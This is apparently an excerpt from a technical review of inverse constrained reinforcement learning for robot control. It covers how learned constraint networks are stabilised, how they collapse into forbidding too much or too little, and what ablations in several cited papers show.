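The right rate also varies by task. Baert and colleagues used constraint rates from 0.0005 to 0.05, a hundredfold range, when they ran the Anwar method as a baseline on eight tasks. Hugessen and colleagues say the constraint rate was the only setting they had to tune in their simplified method. They settled on 0.0001 for three of the five benchmark robots and 0.001 for the other two.

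They also looked for good rates for the full three-part loop, with soft actor-critic as the policy algorithm. They tested two constraint rates, 0.0001 and 0.001, with three multiplier rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, and no combination did well on all five robots. This is a reason not to expect one speed to work everywhere, but it isn't strong evidence against slow constraints, because they had trouble reproducing the benchmark's results with this algorithm at all, and something other than the rates may have been at fault.

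### The risk of moving too slowly

A slow constraint network can also fail to learn enough before the run ends. Hugessen and colleagues ran their sweep for 3 million simulator steps, which allows 600 constraint steps if there is one every 5,000 simulator steps. Their optimizer, Adam, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, each weight could move by roughly 0.06 over the whole run.

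The other danger is that the policy learns behaviour that fits a bad constraint. Suppose an untrained constraint network happens to assign a high cost to speeds between 80 and 120 km/h. A policy trained to convergence under it might settle at 70 km/h and become so consistent that it rarely drives faster. Training on the expert's data will eventually lower the cost of driving at 100 km/h, but the policy then has to reverse behaviour reinforced over hundreds of thousands of steps. In Half-Cheetah, that behaviour might be running in the wrong direction.

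Kim and colleagues set the policy's budget to the expert's cost under the current constraint. If the first constraint is poor, that budget can be so tight that the policy learns nothing, so they add an allowance, starting at 20 for the speed limit and 100 for the position limit, and shrink it to zero during training. The looser early budget limits the harm from a bad constraint without slowing the constraint network down.

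### Correcting for an out-of-date policy

Anwar and colleagues let the constraint network take up to ten steps per round because retraining the policy after each one would take a lot of computation. After the first step, the policy is one that was trained against an earlier version of the network. Their first safeguard is importance weighting, which estimates what the retrained policy would do by giving some of the old policy's samples more weight than others.

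Let $\bar\theta$ be the network's weights when the policy was last trained, and $\theta$ its weights now. Under the maximum-entropy model, the reward cancels when one divides the new probability of a trajectory by the old one:

$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\bar\theta}(\tau)}=\frac{\zeta_\theta(\tau)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(\tau)}\cdot\frac{Z_{\bar\theta}}{Z_\theta}.$$

The first factor is a product over time steps, so small changes at each step compound. If the network raises its permission score by 1% at each of 1,000 steps, the ratio is $1.01^{1000}\approx 21{,}000$. In a batch of ten trajectories where the other nine haven't changed, that trajectory would have 99.96% of the total weight. If the score falls by 1% per step, the ratio is about 0.00004, and the trajectory has almost no weight in the batch.

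The gradient avoids this explosion by weighting each step separately, with $\omega(s,a)=\zeta_\theta(s,a)/\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)$. Replacing the full product with per-step weights requires two approximations. The first treats each step's weight as independent of the rest of the trajectory, although where a robot is now depends on what it did before. The second assumes that the normalizer hardly changes, so that $Z_{\bar\theta}/Z_\theta$ is about 1. Anwar and colleagues justify the second on the grounds that their other safeguard stops the update before the network changes much.

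The assumption that the weights average 1 is least accurate when the update is most useful, because the method explains the expert's choices by shrinking $Z$. In the three-route example, banning A should raise a maximum-entropy agent's use of B from 24% to 73% and of C from 9% to 27%. The uncorrected weights remove A but leave B at 24% and C at 9%, so the agent term is a third of its proper size while the expert term keeps its full size. Dividing by the average weight would fix this. The appendix includes that division in its exact formula, then drops it because of this assumption.

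The weights may steady training for a simpler reason. Multiplying the per-step weight by the gradient of the log score gives

$$\omega\,\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta=\frac{\nabla_\theta\zeta_\theta}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}}.$$

The weight removes the current score from the denominator. Suppose a step's score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. Without the weight, the update pushes down on the network's raw output (before the function that squeezes it between 0 and 1) with a strength of 0.95, and the push stays about that strong however low the score falls. The weight reduces the strength to 0.095. Because the push fades once the network has forbidden the behaviour, the step contributes less to further changes in the parameters it shares with other states.

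Reweighting a batch can't add behaviour that is missing from it. If every sampled trip was at 300 km/h, reweighting can't show that the next policy will drive at 150 km/h.

### Stopping before the policy would change too much

The second brake ends the constraint update early. After each gradient step, Anwar and colleagues estimate how different the retrained policy would be from the current one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples from one become less likely under the other. It isn't symmetric, so they check both directions, with upper bounds

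$$D(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 2\log\bar\omega,\qquad D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta})\le\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\omega(\tau)-\bar\omega)\log\omega(\tau)\big]}{\bar\omega}.$$

Here $\omega(\tau)$ is the full product over a trajectory and $\bar\omega$ is its average over the old policy's trajectories. The update stops if the first bound reaches 10 or the second reaches 2.5.

The first bound appears to contain an error. The derivation in the appendix defines $\omega$ as the old score over the new one, while the algorithm uses the new over the old. With the algorithm's definition, an update that makes the agent's behaviour less permitted gives $\bar\omega<1$, so the bound is negative, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. The check would then trigger only if the average product rose above about 148, as the network became far more permissive. The correct expression is $\log\bar\omega-\mathbb{E}[\log\omega(\tau)]$.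 If the code follows the printed formula, the first check doesn't trigger while the network is learning to forbid behaviour.

The second bound is valid but very sensitive, because it contains the compounding product. Suppose the scores along half of the trajectories stay the same, and those along the other half fall by 1% per step. Over 1,000 steps the bound is about 5.0, twice the threshold, although the actual divergence is only about 0.7. A fall of just over 0.5% per step is enough to stop the update, compared with about 5% per step in an episode of 100 steps. Baert and colleagues kept both thresholds the same in all their runs of the Anwar method, with episodes from 100 to 1,000 steps, so the stopping rule allowed roughly a tenth as much change per step on the longest tasks as on the shortest.

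### The Half-Cheetah ablation

Anwar and colleagues ran the method on Half-Cheetah with five seeds, using both brakes, only one, or neither, and varying the maximum number of constraint steps per round. They plotted reward and constraint violations during training but gave no table of final scores. They concluded that both brakes are important to the method's success.

The experiment supports using importance weights, a divergence check, or both when the network takes several steps per round. With only one step per round, all four versions are the same algorithm, because the network hasn't changed since the last policy training, so every importance weight is 1, and the divergence check comes after the only step. Neither is therefore needed with a single step per round, which is what Hugessen and colleagues use.

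The ablation doesn't test a slower constraint network. All the runs used the full method's Half-Cheetah settings, including a constraint rate of 0.01. A version without brakes might do better at 0.001, and the ablation doesn't show whether the brakes would still help at that rate. The ablation also covers only one robot and one wall, and it evaluates the policy but not the learned constraint.

### How a gradient penalty damps the orbit

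A gradient penalty limits how steeply the cost can change from one state or action to the next. It subtracts

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla_{(s,a)}\,c_\theta(s,a)\big\|^2\Big]$$

from the constraint network's objective, where $\kappa$ sets its strength. The gradient is with respect to the network's inputs, not its weights. Some versions pull the slope towards 1 instead of 0.

The simplest case has the expert at position 0, the agent at position $x$ and a linear cost, $c(s)=ys$. The agent's extra cost is $xy$, which is the familiar game, and the slope of the cost is $y$. The penalty therefore subtracts $\kappa y^2/2$, and the constraint's update becomes

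$$y_{t+1}=(1-h\kappa)\,y_t+h\,x_{t+1}.$$

The orbit now shrinks by an average factor of $\sqrt{1-h\kappa}$ per step for values of $\kappa$ up to about 2. Starting from $(1,0)$ with $h=0.1$, the distance from the solution after 100 steps is:

| Penalty strength $\kappa$ | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.37 |

A moderate penalty works very well here, but a strong one keeps the cost so flat that the agent has little reason to move.

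Without the penalty, the update rule makes $y$ a sum that weights all of the agent's past positions equally. The penalty multiplies the weight of each past position by $1-h\kappa$ at every step, so at $\kappa=1$ only a tenth of it is left after 22 steps. This decay damps the cycle. It is harmless when the correct cost is flat, as it is between two lanes that the expert uses equally, but it works against the policy mixture, which is meant to preserve old bans. In a neural network, the effect depends on where training measures the slope, but a penalty measured near a wall that the agent no longer approaches could slowly lower that wall.

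Even without forgetting, a penalty on slopes blurs sharp boundaries. If the cost rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a distance $d$, the squared slope integrated over that distance is $1/d$. On Half-Cheetah, the cost can rise over one unit of position, which gives a total of 1 and probably does little harm to the policy. On the Pendulum, the cost has to rise within the 0.005 between the point of full reward and the forbidden region, so the total is 200. The same $\kappa$ is unlikely to suit both tasks without rescaling the inputs.

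### Whether ICRL methods use one

Gradient penalties are common in adversarial imitation learning, where the discriminator plays a role much like the constraint network's, but this only modestly supports using them in ICRL. When the agent matches the expert, the ideal discriminator gives the same output everywhere, so a penalty on slopes pulls it towards the right answer, as in the toy game. A constraint network must still have a steep boundary between allowed and forbidden behaviour when the agent matches the expert. Imitation is also usually judged by how well the policy behaves, and a policy might behave well even with a blurred constraint.

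Direct evidence on gradient penalties is lacking in ICRL, as Anwar and colleagues, Baert and colleagues, Hugessen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues describe none on their constraint networks. They stabilize the network in other ways, some of which overlap in effect with a gradient penalty. Kim and colleagues pass the constraint's output through a logarithm and call this important for stable training, but give no comparison without it. Anwar and colleagues and Hugessen and colleagues penalize the size of the cost rather than its gradient.

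Weight decay, which Hugessen and colleagues also use, is the method most similar to a gradient penalty. It shrinks a network's weights a little at each step. In the linear game the two are identical, because the slope of the cost is the weight. In a deeper network, smaller weights also tend to make the output change more gradually. Hugessen and colleagues list the same weight decay, 0.001, for both constraint-network setups they compare, so its effect on stability is also untested.

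## When does the learned constraint forbid too much or too little?

A constraint network can stop changing and still be useless. If it forbids nearly everything or nearly nothing, it no longer separates safe behaviour from unsafe. This is constraint collapse, though papers use different terms for it. Kim and colleagues write of overly conservative constraints and degenerate solutions, and the survey by Liu and colleagues refers to a trivial solution. *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints as logical formulas over sequences of states and actions, uses the phrase "degenerate conservative solutions". Zhang and colleagues call constraints that forbid too much overly restrictive and those that forbid too little overly permissive.

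### The best fit forbids too much

Take the three routes again, with rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and add a route D worth 0. The true constraint closes A and B. D is open, but slow, and the expert always takes C. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of the expert's choice depends on the bans as follows:

| Banned routes | Probability of C |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| A | 24% |
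| A and B | 73% |
| A, B and D | 100% |

The constraint that fits best also forbids D, which is legal, because maximum likelihood always favours forbidding whatever the expert didn't do. A better optimizer therefore reaches the same wrong constraint sooner.

A plain classifier has the same tendency. Qadri and colleagues use the fact that the ideal classifier between agent and expert states assigns the cost

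$$c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

which is infinite wherever the agent goes and the expert never does. Kim and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus makes this worse. The agent then visits every reachable state at least occasionally, so the constraint update has a reason to forbid every state missing from the demonstrations. The bonus that damps cycling can therefore make the constraint too strict.

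The classification task can also be too easy. On the Ant, the network receives 113 numbers describing the robot's state. If the agent swings one leg a little differently from the expert, the network could classify the data perfectly from that leg's motion alone. It could then ignore the robot's position and never learn where the wall is.

### Small doubts multiply, and certainty is hard to undo

Anwar and colleagues multiply the step scores, so a trajectory of 1,000 steps that scores 0.99 at each step has a total score of about 0.00004. Halving its length raises the product to only 0.007. To meet a budget of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, a typical step would need a score of about 0.99999. The training algorithm printed in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues instead adds up the cost of each step. The 1,000-step trajectory still has a total cost of 10 before discounting, as much as ten certain violations.

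Scores as high as 0.99999 cause a different problem. The network's last layer is a sigmoid, which squeezes a raw output $z$ into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The slope of the log score is

$$\frac{\partial \log\zeta}{\partial z}=1-\zeta,$$

which is 0.00001 at a score of 0.99999. If the network has become that sure a region is permitted, and the agent later exploits it, the maximum-entropy update barely pushes back. The Adam optimizer rescales small gradients, but other steps in the same batch can still outweigh this one. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss is less prone to this, because it pushes down on agent data with strength $\zeta$, which is greatest where the network wrongly permits something.

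Total collapse can also stop the cost from affecting which policy is best. If every step costs 1 and all episodes have the same length, every policy has the same total cost, so a constraint that forbids everything works much like one that forbids nothing. If episodes can end early, the policy with the lowest total cost is the one that ends them soonest, for example by falling over.

### Both failures, measured

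The constraint network has no training data from states that neither the agent nor the expert visits, so its output for those states depends on its initial weights and on what it learned about other states.

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues shows how much this matters. Their method works from fixed recordings, with no policy and constraint trained in alternation, so cycling can't explain the results. It combines two training signals:

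- **Counterfactuals.** A learned model of the robot's motion generates variations on the expert's actions and keeps those that appear to earn more than the expert did. An optimal expert would have taken them if they were allowed, so the network learns to forbid them.
- **Optimality conditions.** These use only the expert's data. They ask whether the learned constraint accounts for the expert not adjusting its actions to earn more.

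The researchers trained the constraint with each signal alone, with both, and with a simple loss that only marks the expert's data as allowed. They then measured what share of a separate dataset, recorded from suboptimal policies, each constraint allowed:

| Robot and hidden constraint | Truly allowed | Counterfactuals only | Optimality only | Expert marked as allowed | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
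| Ant, speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 43% | 68% |
| Ant, joint velocities | 63% | 0% | 89% | 48% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 47% | 24% |
| Half-Cheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 43% | 36% |
| Walker, speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 46% | 20% |

Training on counterfactuals alone produced a constraint that forbade everything on all five tasks. Training on the optimality conditions alone produced one that allowed too much on four of them. When the network learned only that the expert's data were allowed, it accepted a little under half of the other data, regardless of how much was actually allowed, and ranked states about as well as chance.

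The constraint that forbade everything still ranked states fairly well, but its cutoff was badly placed. On average, it had a 78% chance of giving a randomly chosen forbidden state a higher cost than a randomly chosen allowed one, the best of all the versions tested. Someone who knew the right cutoff could repair that constraint, but moving the cutoff wouldn't help one that ranks states at random.

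### How good scores can hide a bad constraint

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies only on the transitions that each constraint allowed. On Half-Cheetah, the constraint that forbade everything led to no violations and an average return of −3, while the full method had 54 violating steps per episode and a return of 2,338. Counting only violations would therefore rank the useless constraint above the full method. But forbidding everything doesn't guarantee safety. On the Ant with limited joint velocities, it led to 163 violating steps, against 15 for the full method, presumably because it left the policy nothing to learn from.

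The benchmark's results contain similar warning signs. On Walker, GACL and BC2L had no violations, but their feasible rewards were only 28 and 49, while MECL earned 127 with a violation rate of 19%. A Walker episode ends when the robot loses its balance, so a robot that falls over immediately commits no violations. In a driving task built from recorded German highway traffic, GACL broke the speed limit least often, in 14% of runs against 24% to 33% for the others. But it left the road far more often, and its average reward was −19, while the others were near zero. These results only suggest collapse, because a poorly trained policy could produce the same numbers under a good constraint.

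In a more telling test, Anwar and colleagues learned constraints on the Ant, froze them, and trained two new agents under them. One was an Ant with two disabled legs, and the other was a Point robot rewarded for moving counterclockwise around a circle of radius 10. The Point has no legs, so for that test they relearned the constraints from the Ant's position alone. A wall at −3 cuts off about 40% of the circle.

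Under the constraint from the paper's own method, both agents reached expert-level performance. With the constraints from the binary classifier and the GAIL-style baseline, there were no violations, but the reward was lower than that of an agent that ignored constraints. That agent's reward was very easy to beat, because the scoring ended each episode at the first violation and so counted only the reward it earned before reaching the wall.

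On the original Ant, the GAIL-style baseline had performed as well as Anwar and colleagues' method, and its reward and violation curves showed no sign of a bad constraint. A constraint that forbids everything the expert Ant didn't do would barely affect an Ant that copies the expert, but it would block a robot that needs to go somewhere else. Anwar and colleagues also conclude that the baselines forbid too much, but they infer this from the agents' behaviour over five seeds and don't map the constraints.

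Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from one vehicle can also be too strict for a more agile one. A difference in agility can't be the main explanation here, though, because a constraint learned from the same Ant did transfer.

Liu and colleagues drew the constraints that each method recovered on four 7-by-7 grid worlds in the benchmark. BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly learned policies that matched the expert's well, yet in most settings the recovered constraint was larger than the true one. Banning an extra cell that the best route doesn't use changes neither reward nor violations, but a new goal behind that cell would expose the error. A constraint that is too loose can also go unnoticed if the best route avoids the cells it wrongly permits. Liu and colleagues compared the constraints by eye and gave no figure for how much larger the recovered ones were.

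### Ambiguity is not instability

Several constraints can fit the same behaviour equally well. The survey shows one demonstrated path with three different forbidden regions, all consistent with it. Only the middle region explains why the expert took the long way round. The other two lie where the expert had little reason to go.

Qadri and colleagues prove that the best safe policy for a car in a forest is the same whether the driver avoids only the trees or also avoids every state from which hitting one is inevitable, because entering such a state leads to a tree anyway. Even with a perfect solver and unlimited data, it is therefore impossible to tell from that car's safe demonstrations which of the two constraints the driver followed.

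More varied tasks help, but recovering the constraint exactly requires a great many. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the constraint is unique up to scale. It requires as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs, which is 196 on a 7-by-7 grid with four actions per cell. Each expert must be optimal for its task and limited by the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a blend of the others'. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal for realistic problems and aim for safe behaviour on new tasks instead.

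A steadier multiplier or a slower constraint network can help a run reach a solution, but neither determines which solution it reaches when several constraints fit equally well. This ambiguity can look like instability, since both make runs with different seeds end with different constraints. Recording the network's output on a fixed set of states throughout training could help tell them apart. If the outputs keep swinging, the run is unstable. If every run settles, but on a different constraint, ambiguity is the more likely cause.

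Fixing the constraint's form in advance removes much of the ambiguity but not every error. Zhang and colleagues also tested a setting that specified the constraint as a wall and left only its position to be learned. The true position was −3. Their method estimated −2.98 on Half-Cheetah but −2.05 on Ant, which forbids almost a full unit too much. ICSDICE, an earlier offline method, estimated −1.23 on Half-Cheetah, which is too strict, and −3.99 on Ant, which is too loose.

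### Size penalties and priors

The usual remedy is to prefer small constraints. On a grid, this can be done by subtracting a fixed penalty $\delta$ for each ban from the average log-likelihood. In the four-route example, any penalty between 0.31 and 1.06 gives the correct constraint. A lower penalty lets the constraint ban D as well, and with a higher one the best constraint has no bans instead of two, so a badly chosen penalty can cause either kind of collapse. The right range also depends on the scale of the rewards, and halving them all shrinks it to between 0.47 and 0.66.

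For a neural network, Anwar and colleagues add the term

$$R(\theta)=-\delta\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big|,$$

where the sum covers both the expert's and the agent's trajectories. They set $\delta$ to 0.5 on Half-Cheetah and 0.6 on Ant. (The survey prints this term with a plus sign inside a maximization, which would reward forbidding more, apparently a slip.)

The gradient shows why this penalty may be weak. On an agent trajectory, the constraint update pushes permission down with strength 1, in units of $g_\theta(\tau)$, the gradient of the log permission score. If both terms average over trajectories in the same way, the penalty pushes permission up with strength $\delta\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)$. Since $\delta$ and $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ are both below 1, the penalty can slow the fall in permission for behaviour that only the agent shows, but can't stop it. Once the trajectory's score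 falls to 0.00004, the penalty has almost no effect. It matters most for behaviour that the agent and the expert share, where the two main terms cancel and even a weak penalty can move the score towards 1.

VICRL uses a prior instead. Its distribution over each permission score is a Beta distribution, from a flexible family over numbers from 0 to 1, and the network outputs the two parameters. Training maximizes

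$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}_E\mid\zeta)\big]-\sum_{(s,a)}D\big(q(\zeta\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p(\zeta)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_E$ is the expert's data, $q$ is the learned distribution, $p(\zeta)$ is the prior, and $D$ is the KL divergence between $q$ and the prior. A prior concentrated near 1 favours a more permissive constraint. Unlike a plain size penalty, the divergence also depends on how spread out $q$ is.

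The two terms grow very differently. For illustration, take a Beta(9, 1) prior, whose average is 0.9, and learned distributions whose parameters also add up to 10:

| Average permission score | Size penalty at $\delta=0.5$ | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 21.7 |

The size penalty levels off at 0.5 while the divergence has no upper limit, so although their absolute values aren't comparable, the prior discourages a near-total ban much more strongly. VICRL partly counteracts this by requiring the agent to satisfy all of the constraints drawn from the learned distribution, which makes the policy more cautious under uncertainty. Both the penalty and the prior apply only to sampled behaviour, so they affect states missing from the data only through the network's shared weights.

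Liu and colleagues conclude from their grid worlds that such regularization had a limited impact. MECL and VICRL both include it, and their constraints were still mostly too large. The benchmark doesn't test either method without its regularizer, so the results don't show how much worse the problem would have been.

Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of a penalty that has the opposite effect. It penalizes the size of the network's output on expert data, which keeps that data close to the cutoff and makes the constraint more likely to reject anything else. When they removed the penalty from a version trained on counterfactuals and expert data marked as allowed, the share of data allowed rose on all five tasks. On Hopper it rose from 9% to 45%, matching the true share. The ranking of states changed only modestly, so the penalty mostly moved the cutoff and did little to help the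 network distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

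## Is training steadier without the inner constrained problem?

Most of the stabilizers discussed so far still train the policy, the multiplier and the constraint network at the same time. Hugessen and colleagues remove the multiplier. They train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the known reward minus the learned cost, so the constraint network has to produce costs that are large enough on their own to deter violations.

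### How the network absorbs the multiplier

The argument starts from the three-player game of Kim and colleagues,

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\;J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of cost functions the network can represent. The policy responds only to the product $\lambda c$. Suppose the network gives speeding a cost of 1 and the multiplier is 5. A network that gives speeding a cost of 5, with the multiplier fixed at 1, produces exactly the same penalty. If $\mathcal F$ always contains the second network when it contains the first, the multiplier is redundant, and the game becomes

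$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\;\min_{\pi}\;\;J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c).$$

The theorem is that both games have the same optimal value if $\mathcal F$ is a convex cone. The important property is that multiplying any allowed cost function by a nonnegative number gives another allowed cost function. The smaller game can't have a higher value, because the three-player game allows $\lambda=1$. Its value can't be lower either, because any pair $(\lambda,c)$ in the three-player game corresponds to the single cost function $\lambda c$ in the smaller one.

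A second part of the theorem covers costs that are weighted sums of fixed features, with unrestricted weights. In that case ICRL is an instance of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which learns a reward from demonstrations. Existing IRL algorithms can then infer constraints by adding the known reward to whatever they learn. But unrestricted weights allow negative costs, which reward the agent for some behaviour instead of forbidding it.

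If rewards are never negative and $\mathcal F$ contains the reward function, both games also share the useless solution $c=r$. It cancels the reward everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Neither game's value can exceed zero, because the policy player can always copy the expert, and $c=r$ reaches that bound. Equal optimal values therefore don't guarantee that either version will find a sensible constraint.

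### Which premises hold in practice

A sigmoid output breaks the scaling condition because it can't exceed 1. If speeding earns an extra 3 per step, no penalty between 0 and 1 can remove the incentive, but multiplying the penalty by 5 could. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* rules out sigmoid outputs for this reason. GACL uses a sigmoid but takes its logarithm, so the penalty, $-\log\zeta$, can be any positive number, and a flexible enough network can make it 5 times larger. GACL was therefore already close to the two-player game.

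Folding the multiplier into the cost also requires scaling the budget. If a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 5 is replaced by a cost of 5, a budget of 10 has to rise to 50. Kim and colleagues set the budget to the expert's own cost under the current constraint, so it scales with the costs. The two-player game has no budget and instead pushes the agent's cost towards the expert's.

The reduction also works for only one task at a time. In their multi-task game, Kim and colleagues give each task its own multiplier. If cooking needs a penalty of exactly 5 on some behaviour and cleaning needs exactly 2, a shared cost of 1 can provide both with multipliers of 5 and 2, but a single network without multipliers can't. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that a shared penalty may not exist even when both rewards are known.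 Their example has two actions, each allowed at most half the time, so the only safe policy is an even split. That policy is optimal only if both actions earn the same after the penalty. Before the penalty, they earn the same under one reward and differ by 1 under the other, so no single penalty can make them equal in both cases. This is less of a problem for a hard constraint, because one sufficiently large penalty can serve both tasks.

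In the same example with a single task, always taking the first action is also optimal when the two actions are tied, but it breaks the constraint. Lindner and colleagues conclude that IRL alone can't guarantee safety. However, holding a Lagrange multiplier at its correct value leaves the same tie. An entropy bonus helps in both cases because it favours an even split between tied actions.

Without an upper limit on costs, the regret guarantee of Kim and colleagues no longer applies, because it requires a compact set of constraints and a set closed under scaling is unbounded. If the agent has spent 1% more of its time in one lane than the expert has, a fixed cost of a million on that lane would have scored 10,000 per step. A larger cost would have scored even more, so the regret against the best fixed cost has no upper limit. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that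 deep constraint networks usually fall outside these guarantees anyway.

### The hidden multiplier

Two problems with the same optimum can train very differently, and removing the multiplier doesn't remove the dynamics that made it overshoot. Suppose the network's cost is a fixed pattern $\hat c$ times an adjustable scale $w$. A gradient step on the constraint objective then gives

$$w\;\leftarrow\; w+\eta\,\big(J(\pi,\hat c)-J(\pi_E,\hat c)\big).$$

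Apart from the floor at zero, this is the standard multiplier update with the budget set to the expert's cost. The scale still accumulates past violations, so it can overshoot as a multiplier can.

Removing the inner constrained problem eliminates one learning rate, and constraint updates can no longer disrupt a separate multiplier. But the remaining learning rate now controls both how fast the penalty grows and how fast the boundary moves. The penalty also reacts more slowly, changing once every 5,000 simulator steps in Hugessen and colleagues' settings, whereas a multiplier can change after every batch. Remedies such as PID control have no separate multiplier to act on.

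Hugessen and colleagues treat which version is easier to optimize as a practical question, and they don't claim to have settled it. They propose several changes to make the simpler version, which has no inner constrained problem, work better.

### A penalty on the expert's cost

Their basic version clips the network's output to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards by a running mean and variance. Clipping violates the scaling condition, since a cost of 5 times a multiplier of 5 is 25, which is out of range. They argue that rescaled rewards should rarely need such a large penalty. That is plausible for a wall, where every step on the wrong side adds to the cost, but less so for a brief violation that leads to a long stretch of extra reward. Clipping also stops learning outside the range, because changing the weights no longer changes the output.

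The improved version uses a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 5 multiplies every cost by 5, so the scaling condition holds. To keep costs from exploding, the constraint network minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c^2],$$

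with $\kappa=0.1$. (The paper's equation has the first two terms with the opposite signs, apparently a slip, because minimizing it would raise the expert's cost.)

The squared term applies only to the expert's data. If the network could set each state's cost separately, the minimum at a state the expert visits would be

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{2\kappa}\left(\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)}-1\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency of visits. With $\kappa=0.1$, the cost is 5 where the agent goes twice as often as the expert and zero where they go equally often. At states the expert never visits, there is no minimum. The cost rises for as long as the agent keeps going there, and the squared term doesn't pull it down once the agent leaves.

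The penalty therefore acts as damping on behaviour that the expert and agent share, which is where the two-lane game keeps cycling. At a step size of 0.1, it shrinks the orbit by about 22% every 100 steps. A gradient penalty can damp the cycle faster, but it can also weaken old bans. With this penalty, only changes in shared weights and the network's weight decay can weaken them.

One drawback is that the penalty assumes the expert's true cost is zero. Under a soft constraint, the expert may commit some violations within the budget, and the penalty then pushes their learned cost too low.

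### Separate critics, warm starts and resets

Hugessen and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic, which relies on a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward after an action. Normally the critic would estimate reward minus learned cost as one number. They use two critics instead,

$$Q(s,a)=Q_r(s,a)-Q_c(s,a),$$

one for the known reward and one for the learned cost. After a constraint update, only the cost critic has to learn a new function. Lagrangian methods usually have this separation already, so it might account for some of their advantage over earlier IRL baselines.

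In the versions with separate critics, the policy also first trains for 500,000 steps without the cost critic. This warm start gives the constraint network good examples of what a reward-seeking agent would do, but the policy may then have to unlearn running through the wall.

Another change is to reset the last layer of a network periodically, because networks that have trained for a long time can lose plasticity, the ability to adapt to new targets. Hugessen and colleagues worry in particular that early training will bias the policy towards ignoring constraints, although their warm start deliberately trains such a policy for the first tenth of the run. When they combine resets with separate critics, they reset only the cost critic, which preserves the reward estimates.

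### What the ablation found

Hugessen and colleagues tested five versions on the benchmark's five robot tasks, with five seeds each and 5 million simulator steps per run. They scored the last 50 test episodes and used four statistics to summarize feasible reward and violation rate across tasks.

| Change | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty instead of clipping | higher, significant on three of four statistics | slightly higher, not significant |
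| Squared penalty plus separate critics | slightly lower than with the penalty alone | similar |
| Squared penalty plus resets | little change | slightly higher |
| Squared penalty plus both | slightly higher, rarely significant | slightly lower, rarely significant |

The squared penalty made the largest difference, especially on Walker. Separate critics and resets helped only when combined, and the overall gain was marginal. It was larger on Half-Cheetah and the Pendulum, though results varied widely between seeds. Hugessen and colleagues suggest the combination helps because resets let the cost critic adapt quickly while the reward critic keeps what it has learned.

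The first comparison switched to the squared penalty, but it also replaced the clipped output with a leaky ReLU and dropped the reward rescaling, so any of the three changes could have caused the gain. The test of separate critics has a similar problem because it also includes the warm start.

A bigger limitation is that none of the five versions has a multiplier. Judging the effect of removing it would require runs with the same code and policy algorithm that differ only in whether the multiplier is used. Hugessen and colleagues' multiplier version didn't work well, and their comparison with MECL also changes the policy algorithm, so they don't conclude that IRL is always better. They also list the variance of their method's results as a priority for future work, so the ablation is better evidence that the simpler method can work than that it trains more steadily.

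*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies the method to a small driving robot, with speed as the known reward and lane-keeping as the constraint. The post ran three seeds of 4 million steps each. On a large loop, the learned constraint nearly doubled the time the robot spent in its lane compared with training on speed alone, though the robot still left the lane at times. A policy that had to learn the whole reward from demonstrations mostly failed to drive forward. Knowing part of the reward helped here, but again there was no version with a multiplier for comparison.

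### A different way to drop the constrained problem

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, go further and don't try to recover a constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a discriminator to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. As that likelihood falls, the agent learns less from the task reward and more from a penalty. SafeQIL also discourages the critic from valuing an unfamiliar state above a matched state from the demonstrations, so a high reward alone can't make the unfamiliar state attractive.

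They trained it on 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and compared it with several methods, including VICRL, which keeps the inner constrained problem. The table gives the average safety cost and its standard deviation over three seeds.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 34 ± 3 | 63 ± 11 |
| Point robot, circle inside a boundary | 29 ± 8 | 5 ± 1 |
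| Car, press buttons | 70 ± 73 | 35 ± 23 |
| Car, push a box | 57 ± 30 | 56 ± 71 |

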